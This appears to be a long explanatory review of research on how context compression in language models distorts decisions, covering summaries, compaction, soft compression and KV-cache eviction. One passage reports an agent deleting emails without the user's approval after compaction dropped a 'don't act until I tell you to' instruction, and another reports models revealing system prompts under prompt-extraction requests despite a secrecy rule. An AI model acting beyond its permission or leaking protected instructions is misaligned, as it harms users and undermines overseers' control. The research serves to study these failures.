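The other pattern is model dependency: the size or direction of the shift depends on which model writes the summary. Summaries from some of the four compressors tended to move decisions about companies towards bearish, and summaries from others towards bullish. When two different compressors summarized the same document, their summaries led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. Instability in the decision models explains some of this disagreement, but those models reached the same decision about 90% of the time when given the same source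 again.

An investor who always uses the same compressor could therefore have a consistent tilt across a whole portfolio without noticing it. That would be a compression bias for that investor, even if the tilts of different compressors cancelled out across the market.

Agentic Context Compression, the proposed remedy, uses this disagreement to find errors. GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each write a summary with the contextual prompt. An agent then looks for claims or omissions on which the summaries differ, searches the source for the relevant terms and reads the surrounding text. In one case, Lockheed Martin's management had described an opportunity in missile defence as fluid and not yet quantifiable, and the two summaries treated this caution differently. The agent chooses the summary that overstates the source least and covers it best. It doesn't edit the summary, because in early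 tests editing tended to separate facts from their context again.

Most of the gain seems to come from the contextual prompt. The full method reduced flips by a further 1.7 points on quarterly reports and 2.2 on earnings calls, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test with one decision model, the agent's choice between two summaries produced fewer flips than a random choice between them, by 2.0 points on reports and 3.7 on calls, though only the difference on calls was significant. Even with the full method, decisions changed about three times as often as on rereading.

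A good summary may also lead to better decisions than the full source. The researchers tried their method in a commercial product that forecasts share prices, and measured how well its predictions ranked companies by their returns in the next quarter. Predictions from the method's summaries scored 8.3% higher than those from the original documents and 23.8% higher than those from naive summaries, which implies that naive summaries did about 13% worse than the originals. However, the case study reports only relative changes and covers three quarters, a short period for judging share-price forecasts.

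All the main results come from models' decisions, and the researchers did not test whether human analysts would change their minds the same way.

### What models treat as important

Comparing summaries reveals an omission only if at least one of them includes the missing information. In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models summarise each document at several controlled lengths and counted how often each piece of information appeared. Information that survives even in the shortest summaries is presumably what the model treats as most important. The models largely selected the same information, and their selections differed sharply from those of older summarisation systems. Selections were more similar among models from the same family than among models of the same size.

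*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025) also found that models made highly consistent choices about what to include in a summary, but these choices only weakly matched people's views of what was important. Asking a model what it considers important did not reveal its actual choices, so a user can't rely on its answer to learn what a summary is likely to omit.

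These results fit the disagreement between financial compressors, because two summaries can share most of their facts and still differ on the one that decides a close case. They also suggest a limit to Agentic Context Compression. If both compressors treat the same caveat as unimportant, their summaries won't differ on it and the agent will have no reason to check the source. Using models from different families should reduce this risk, though Zhou and colleagues' results suggest some of it will remain.

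### Weaker faithfulness to the middle

Where a passage sits in the input also affects how accurately a summary reports it. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, generated summaries of news articles, scientific papers and other long inputs, most of them divided into five documents or sections. They used a model called MiniCheck to score whether the source supported each summary sentence. They then matched each sentence to the part of the source that supported it best, so a part didn't score badly just because the summary said little about it.

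On four of the six datasets, summaries were generally less faithful to the middle of the source than to its beginning and end. However, faithfulness varied more linearly with position on a set of news reports that contradict each other, where the instructions explicitly asked for a synthesis. On the longest inputs, Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to the middle than to the ends.

The researchers also moved the most important documents and measured the overall faithfulness of GPT-4o's summaries:

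| Dataset | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position in the two shorter datasets. In the sets of 100 documents, which average about 88,000 words, the end was best by a wide margin. Similarly, when Veseli and colleagues filled context windows with irrelevant text, the advantage of early information disappeared but the advantage of information at the end remained.

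MiniCheck is fairly inaccurate. Its balanced accuracy against human judgments averaged 63.3% in Wan and colleagues' comparison, where guessing would score 50%. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but the gap of nearly 22 points between first and last in the longest inputs is harder to dismiss.

Telling GPT-4o to focus on a particular part helped somewhat. More elaborate methods, including one that updated a running summary as each new document arrived, did worse than an ordinary prompt. The running-summary method tended either to keep the existing summary, and so stay faithful to the first document, or to focus on the last document. Repeated compaction works in a similar way, so it may have the same weakness.

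### Changes of framing

A summary can also change the tone of a text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared the sentiment of product reviews and news interviews with that of summaries written by language models. On average, the models changed the sentiment in 26.42% of cases. In 10.12%, the summary put noticeably more weight on the beginning of the text than on the middle, which the researchers call primacy bias. If a review opens with praise and then describes a fault, its summary could therefore be more favourable than the review itself.

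A summary's change of tone can affect people's decisions. In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews, a difference of 32 percentage points that the abstract gives as "32%". The researchers chose examples with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive, so the result applies to badly distorted summaries and may not hold for typical ones.

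The 26.42% rate probably includes some measurement error. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-4o mini classified the sentiment of both texts, and any inconsistency in its judgements would count as a change. A control like the rereading test in the financial study would show how much of the rate comes from this inconsistency. Most of the models tested were small. The largest with a stated size had 27 billion parameters, and the only commercial one was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

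### Conclusions broader than the research supports

In science, the qualifications that a summary drops often limit the scope of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- A statement about a certain number of participants becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
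- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation to act on it.

Overall, the odds of containing a broad conclusion were twice as high for the summaries as for the original abstracts, but the models varied widely. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Summaries by the three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they contained one.

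When Peters and Chin-Yee told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the instruction backfired, and the number of its medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 to 80. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, helped; the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

People don't necessarily make the same mistake. The researchers compared models' summaries of full medical articles with those experts had written of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

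Some of this broadening may be a matter of style. Changing "the treatment reduced pain" to "the treatment reduces pain" counts as a broader conclusion, although many readers would understand both as reports of one study. Peters and Chin-Yee measured the wording of the summaries, not what readers concluded from it, and did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims.

### Instructions lost in compaction

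In a long session, the summary has to preserve instructions as well as evidence. The preprint *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model receives only the compacted context in later steps, so it no longer sees information that compaction discards. The agent may be able to reread a file, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation is lost unless the user repeats it.

*Lost in Context Compaction*, a preprint by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), examines "side constraints," its term for instructions about how to carry out a task that remain in force throughout the task. In one experiment, an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." When the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to go on.

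In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) in which the summary omitted the instruction and 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the summary included it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because the summary could also describe the task as deleting emails instead of suggesting which ones to delete.

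Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 constraints into histories from chats, tool use and online research, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns, or extracting tokens with a version of LLMLingua, preserved almost none of the constraints placed at the start of a history. GPT-5.4 Mini, the best compactor, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the prompt and the type of history.

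The chat histories may exaggerate the problem. Each one joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a compactor could reasonably treat an early instruction as no longer relevant. But the openly available compactors kept only about 5% of constraints in the research histories, which were single continuous sessions. And of 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, no compactor kept more than 28.6%.

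Retention of constraints reached about 90% on tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens but fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens, although the summaries stayed about the same length. Context load can therefore make compression less reliable without making the model more inclined to agree. In the chat and research histories, constraints near the end were kept more often, perhaps because they were closer to the request for a summary.

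Emphasizing constraints helped only a little. With one compactor, adding the words "This is an important constraint" raised retention on tool-use histories from 9.1% to 22.0%. Storing constraints separately from the summary worked better. A small model read each user message and copied any constraint into a list, which the system attached to the summary. The list preserved 90–95% of constraints, and accuracy on two-option questions about them rose from about 54% to 93–96%. However, the small model read only the user's messages, so the list would not preserve corrections by the assistant, which some memory systems lost in the experiments on stored misconceptions.

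The October preprint *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked whether rules survived repeated compactions. On average, about one of three rules had disappeared after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Each compaction after the first removed an average of only about 7% of the remaining rules, which suggests that a rule in one summary usually passes into the next. Protecting instructions during the first compaction may therefore matter most.

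The same preprint found that models with million-token windows achieved almost the same task scores when the researchers forced compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. A developer looking only at these scores would conclude that compaction was harmless.

### Brevity bias and context collapse

Some agents maintain a written guide to a task and revise it as they gain experience. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes two ways such a guide can deteriorate. One is brevity bias, a tendency for repeated optimisation to produce short, generic instructions. For example, the guide might drop a warning that a particular tool returns incomplete results and instead tell the agent to check its work carefully.

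Context collapse is more abrupt and can happen when a model rewrites the whole guide at each step. In a case study on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, the guide grew large before the model replaced it with a much shorter, less informative version, and performance dropped sharply.

Longer guides aren't always better. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes both brevity and verbosity biases in earlier methods. Its own method produced contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so a fixed target length would probably suit some tasks badly.

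These are losses of useful detail, and the studies don't test whether those losses favour a particular answer. An agent that loses a warning about a tool will make more mistakes, but losing the warning doesn't give it a new reason to believe a claim.

### Whether the losses favour the dominant conclusion

The insurer's summary made the leading conclusion stronger, and most of these measures could not detect that. In the financial study, a flip occurs when the decision moves away from the source's most probable label, so a summary that raised the probability of a bullish outcome from 84% to 96% would not cause one. Its TVD would be 0.12, not far from the average of 0.153 for naive summaries of quarterly reports. But a fall from 84% to 72% would give the same TVD, because TVD does not reflect the direction of a change.

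The researchers recorded whether each shift was bearish or bullish. Combining this with the source's original label would show whether compression tends to strengthen or weaken the leading view. Decontextualisation should often strengthen a headline because it removes opposing evidence, but it could also reverse a close decision that depended on the caveats.

The sentiment study gives a more direct, if rough, answer. In the earlier version, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, break down the changes by type. Adding up the published figures for four models gives these ranges, as percentages of all summaries:

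| Source | Towards neutral | Away from neutral | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 9.5–28.1 | 2.4–3.1 | 1.6–4.0 |
| News interviews | 11.2–15.5 | 9.7–11.5 | 0.1–0.8 |

Summaries of reviews were mostly more neutral than the reviews themselves, as expected if summarizing removes evidence without favouring a side. Summaries of interviews moved toward neutral about as often as away from it. These figures don't account for how many sources were neutral to begin with, and if few reviews were neutral, few summaries could move away from neutral. Even so, the figures offer little support for the idea that summaries generally exaggerate the prevailing sentiment.

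Summaries of many people's opinions may behave differently. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* cites Lei and colleagues (2024), who found that such summaries can amplify the majority's view and weaken the minority's, and Aghaebe and colleagues (2026), who found that models may resolve disagreements without saying so and suppress minority viewpoints. These findings are the closest match to the insurer's file, because one side is larger in the source and the summary makes it look even larger.

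Peters and Chin-Yee also found that most models broadened conclusions more often than they narrowed them. They subtracted the number of originals with broad conclusions from the number of summaries with broad conclusions, and most models scored well above zero. A broader conclusion is usually a stronger version of the study's own, so a reader who relies on the summary will tend to be too confident in the conclusion.

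*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that in real coding sessions, summaries produced by compaction dropped instructions about how to work and exclusions such as "don't touch X" far more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent could therefore remember that it should rebuild a payment page but forget that it must leave the customer database alone. Its summary would then give it more reasons to act than to hold back, even though it had not become more confident in any claim.

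## Experiments on compression inside the model

Readers can check a written summary against its source, but soft compression and KV-cache methods change only the numbers inside the model, so they leave no shortened text to check.

### From a passage to a few vectors

Soft compression usually involves a compressor, which reads the text, and a decoder, which works from the compressor's output. The preprint *When Less is More* uses a typical design:

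1. Software cuts the text into segments of 256 tokens.
2. It adds special memory tokens to the end of each segment: 64 for fourfold compression, 16 for sixteenfold and 4 for 64-fold.
3. The compressor processes the segment, and the memory tokens gather information from the text through attention.
4. The system keeps the vectors that the compressor's last layer computes for the memory tokens and discards the rest.
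5. A conversion step adapts these vectors to the decoder, which receives them instead of the text.

During training, the decoder must reproduce each segment word for word from the vectors and predict the next segment. Training updates only the compressor and the conversion step, so the compressor has to learn to produce vectors that the decoder can already use.

A user could ask the decoder to reproduce the passage, but the result would mix what the vectors contain with what the decoder guesses. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, trained two decoders to recover text from the same kind of compressed tokens. In the 2024 preprint version, a decoder based on an 8-billion-parameter model recovered 77.3% of the tokens at fourfold compression, and a single-layer decoder recovered 53.9%. The larger decoder may be better at reading the compressed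 tokens, at guessing plausible words, or both.

### Larger compressors and altered facts

*When Less is More* trained nine compressors at three compression rates each. Five were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four were Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 90 billion. All used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama decoder in the main experiments. The larger compressors had lower training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, which would normally suggest that they preserved the text better.

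The first test is for knowledge overwriting, in which a model's prior belief replaces what the text says. It uses 1,954 passages that contradict established facts, for example by stating that Einstein was born in France. After each passage is compressed and reconstructed, a multiple-choice question about the fact includes the passage's answer and answers that general knowledge would suggest.

The second test looks for semantic drift, in which the topic stays the same but the relations between its parts change. In the preprint's example, a source says the dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin, and the reconstruction says Thorin is funny, except for the dwarves. Another model wrote 20 questions about each passage, covering details such as who did what to whom.

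The table shows the results at sixteenfold compression. Overlap is the BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the reconstruction repeats the original wording. The other columns give the percentage of questions answered correctly according to the source.

| Compressor | Overlap | Altered facts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.83 | 82 | 80 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.86 | 82 | 83 |
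| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | 83 | 83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 81 | 76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 67 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 78 | 83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 82 | 83 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.85 | 70 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.86 | 65 | 60 |

The 90B compressor had the highest overlap of the Llama models and the lowest accuracy on both sets of questions. It made both kinds of error on a passage about the blue-banded bee, which shakes pollen loose from flowers. It changed the insect to a honey bee and had the flower shake pollen onto the bees, while the smallest Qwen compressor preserved both facts.

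Accuracy barely changes with size up to 4 billion parameters, and most of the drop occurs in the 11B, 32B and 90B models. Two of those are image-reading models from which the researchers removed the vision components, so they differ from the smaller Llama models in more than size. All nine compressors also used the same learning rate, which may suit some sizes better than others. The researchers varied the balance between the two training goals, but report this only for the 0.6B and 4B compressors.

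The choice of questions also exaggerates the gaps between compressors. The researchers removed every altered-fact question that all five Qwen compressors answered correctly at sixteenfold compression. If one compressor answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 900, the gap is 5 percentage points. Removing 700 questions that both answered correctly leaves 250 and 200 correct answers out of 300, which widens the gap to about 17 points. The ranking stays the same, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often overwriting would occur in ordinary documents.

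A weak decoder does not seem to be the cause. With a 32B decoder, the 32B Qwen compressor scored 63% and 74% on the two sets of altered facts, while a 4B compressor with a 4B decoder scored 66% and 81%. Large compressors also did worse on ordinary questions. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, the answering model had an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 33.3 with the original passages and 9.1 with no passages. After fourfold compression, it scored 24.1 with the 0.6B compressor and 14.6 with the 32B one.

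*Simple Context Compression* reports the opposite trend, with quality improving as models grow from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Differences between the studies may explain the conflicting results. Its largest model is smaller than those whose accuracy on altered facts fell sharply. It also enlarges the compressor and decoder together and uses ordinary reading questions, for which a model's prior belief will often be correct.

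The explanation in *When Less is More* is that larger compressors spread information more widely. It measures this spread by the effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total strength that lies in direction i. If two directions each have half the strength, the effective rank is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4. Among the Qwen compressors, it rose from 857 for the smallest to 1,169 for the largest. The researchers suggest that this wider spread leaves more room for familiar alternatives, such as a red strawberry where the text describes a white one.

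Trimming the weakest directions from the 8B compressor's vectors raised accuracy on one set of altered facts from 89.3% to 91.0%, but trimming more reduced it to 78.0%. The gain is small, so most of the support for this explanation comes from correlations.

### Why overwriting can strengthen a prior belief

Overwriting is the most direct route from compression to confirmation of a prior belief, because it replaces contrary evidence with apparent support. In the earlier head-office example, the model starts with odds of 4 to 1 on Leeds. If the only passage is the official register's entry, which favours Hull by 20 to 1, there are three possible outcomes:

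| What reaches the model | Odds of Leeds | Probability of Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| The entry, saying Hull | 4/20 | 17% |
| Nothing, because compression dropped the entry | 4 | 80% |
| The entry, rewritten to say Leeds | 4 × 20 | 99% |

Omitting a passage that contradicts the model's prior belief leaves that belief unchanged, but rewriting the passage to agree with the belief makes the model almost certain of it. The model's answer then matches the compressed text, so checking it against that text would not reveal the error. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with retrieved passages, models nearly always gave up a prior answer when every passage opposed it. This correction fails if the compressor has already changed the opposing passage to support the prior answer.

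This example assumes that the compressor and the answering model share a belief. If their beliefs differ, overwriting could instead push the answering model towards one it did not hold.

### Gist tokens and surprising details

Deng and colleagues studied gist tokens, which a single model inserts into the text to store a condensed version of it. The model processes the text in segments of about 2,000 tokens. In the most successful version, it keeps the keys and values of the gist tokens and discards those of the ordinary tokens around them. At fourfold compression, the model inserts one gist token for every four ordinary ones.

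The table compares this version with the same Llama 3.1 8B model using the full text. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Full text | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved passages | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 55.4 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Synthetic recall | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 |
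| Learning from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 49.3 |

Compression only slightly reduced performance on questions about the general subject of a text, but performance on synthetic recall, which requires repeating exact details, fell by more than half even at fourfold compression. A developer who tested only document questions could miss this drop. Deng and colleagues identify three patterns of failure.

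The first is "lost by the boundary", in which the model performs worse when it starts writing near the beginning of a segment, where it has gist tokens from earlier segments but little uncompressed recent text. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy was 49.1% when writing began mid-segment and 31.9% when it began at a boundary.

"Lost if surprise" describes the loss of details that do not fit the topic. The researchers inserted a sentence giving a special food or number for either the document's subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At fourfold compression, recall was almost identical for both. At eightfold, the model recalled 50.7% of the foods for the document's subject and 35.8% for Mr. Tree, and at sixteenfold the figures were 26.0% and 18.0%. Numbers followed the same pattern. Surprising content was therefore lost more often, but only when compression was strong enough to make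 space scarce.

Mr. Tree is off-topic, however, and the model has no prior about his favourite food. The experiment shows that compression favours content that fits the document, not that it favours content that matches the model's priors. For example, a clause in a supplier contract that forbids price rises is on-topic even if it contradicts the model's priors.

In the third pattern, "lost along the way", the model starts to repeat a long detail correctly and then makes a mistake. When recalling 32-digit identifiers, it got the first 8 digits right in 77.3% of cases, the first 16 in 52.5% and all 32 in 38.2%. If each group of eight digits had an independent 77.3% chance of being right, all four groups would be right about 36% of the time, so the errors seem to accumulate at a fairly steady rate. Uncompressed models were about as accurate on all 32 digits as on the first eight.

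Additional training to reconstruct the text from each gist token raised synthetic recall at fourfold compression from 40.6 to 62.0, still far below the full-text score. The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and context windows of 16,000 tokens, so larger systems may lose less.

### The effect of training data

A model's priors come from its training data. In the preprint *Data Distribution Matters*, Lv, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied this data directly. They trained small compressors and decoders from scratch, some on web text and others on a mixture of mostly scientific papers, code and mathematics. They then had the compressor-decoder pairs reproduce web text after fourfold compression.

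A compressor and decoder with 500 million parameters each, both trained on web text, had an F1 score of 81.6. Replacing only the compressor with one trained on the technical mixture reduced the score to 75.9, and replacing only the decoder reduced it to 69.4. Lv and colleagues conclude that the decoder's training data matters most.

Other results in the preprint do not support that conclusion. When the text to reproduce was technical, a web-trained compressor with a technical decoder scored 46.3, while a technical compressor with a web-trained decoder scored 47.7. In a test with ready-made Qwen2.5 models on web text, a coding compressor with a general decoder had a BLEU score of 64.6, compared with 72.3 for a general compressor with a coding decoder and 80.0 for two general models. Mismatched training data consistently lowered scores, but whether the compressor or the decoder matters more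 seems to depend on the models and the text.

Texts that were harder for the compressor to predict were also reconstructed less accurately. This is consistent with gist tokens losing surprising details, and suggests that unusual documents are at greater risk than routine ones. But the measures only record overlap with the original wording, so they don't show whether the errors moved towards the models' prior beliefs.

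### How a model discards stored tokens

KV-cache eviction works on the original tokens and adds no new ones. As *MomentKV* (2026) explains, the system permanently removes the lowest-scoring tokens until the cache fits a fixed budget. It can do this once, after the model has read the prompt, or repeatedly as the model writes.

The preprint by Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, compares several scoring rules:

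- StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, regardless of content.
- H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention in total.
- SnapKV keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt.
- K-Norm uses the size of each token's key vector as a substitute for attention.

Many methods combine such rules. They can also give different budgets to different layers and attention heads, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026). A word may therefore be kept in one part of the model and dropped from another, so a developer may have no single shortened document to show the user.

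After eviction, the remaining tokens share all the attention. Suppose a head gives 50% of its weight to the manager's remark that suppliers can raise prices, 30% to a clause that permits this and 20% to an exception that forbids it. If the system evicts the exception, the other two weights rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. Eviction can make the leading conclusion look stronger by removing the weaker side, like the insurer's one-sided summary. No experiment described here tests whether counter-evidence tends to receive the lowest scores.

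SnapKV could be another source of confirmation bias, because the end of the prompt affects what the model keeps. If the prompt ends with a leading question, clauses that match the question's wording may be more likely to be kept. This is also untested.

Position also affects the selection. *Coverage-Driven KV Cache Eviction for Efficient and Improved Inference of LLM* (2026) finds that SnapKV's scores strongly favour the end of the prompt across layers and heads. In one multiple-choice example, the correct answer was the first of four options and received very little attention. A contract followed by a long discussion could similarly receive low scores.

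Better scoring rules may help, but *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) proves that choosing what to evict is NP-complete, so no known method always finds the best selection quickly. It also shows that keeping only the top-scoring entries can produce arbitrarily large bias. "Bias" here means an error in the model's attention calculation, which may or may not push its answer towards a particular conclusion.

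### Uneven loss among instructions

Chen and colleagues tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using prompts that contained more than one instruction. As compression increased, the models stopped following some instructions much earlier than others. In one experiment, the system prompt began with a rule against revealing it, followed by a task instruction. The researchers compressed the system prompt and then asked the model either to do the task or to repeat everything it had been told.

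The models generally kept following the task instruction at high levels of compression, but they began to reveal their instructions at much lower levels, so checking only the task would have shown little wrong. At the highest levels, they revealed less because they no longer had enough of the text to repeat.

The contents of the cache explained much of this pattern. Several methods, especially StreamingLLM and SnapKV, kept a far larger share of the task instruction than of the secrecy rule. When the task instruction came first, the models quickly became worse at following it, though the pattern did not exactly reverse.

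The researchers' remedy, which they call fair eviction, gives each instruction a share of the budget in proportion to its length. If a rule has 80 tokens, a task has 120 and the budget is 100, the system keeps 40 tokens of the rule and 60 of the task. The researchers scored fair eviction by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 with Llama and 0.18 with Qwen, but improved the other four methods by less than 0.05.

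Keeping an equal share of each instruction is not enough if the system keeps the wrong tokens. K-Norm treated the two instructions almost equally but performed poorly because it discarded important words from both. Protecting a few key phrases by hand also helped, but a developer has to know in advance which phrases matter, which is feasible for a short list of rules and much harder for a hundred-page contract.

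### When compression helps

Removing text can also improve an answer. Du and colleagues nearly doubled Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics by replacing about 26,000 tokens of irrelevant essays with recited evidence. Attention dilution theory predicts this kind of gain. In the earlier example of one relevant token in a context of 100,000, deleting three-quarters of the tokens while keeping the relevant one raises its share of the attention from about 0.15% to about 0.59%.

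Compression inside the model has also produced a gain. When Deng and colleagues gave a model many worked examples of a task, its score rose from 62.3 with the full text to 70.6 with fourfold compression. A version that received further training but no compression scored only 60.0, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. Nor does the removal of distractors, because the examples were relevant to the task. The gain shrank slightly at eightfold compression, and at sixteenfold the score fell to 49.3.
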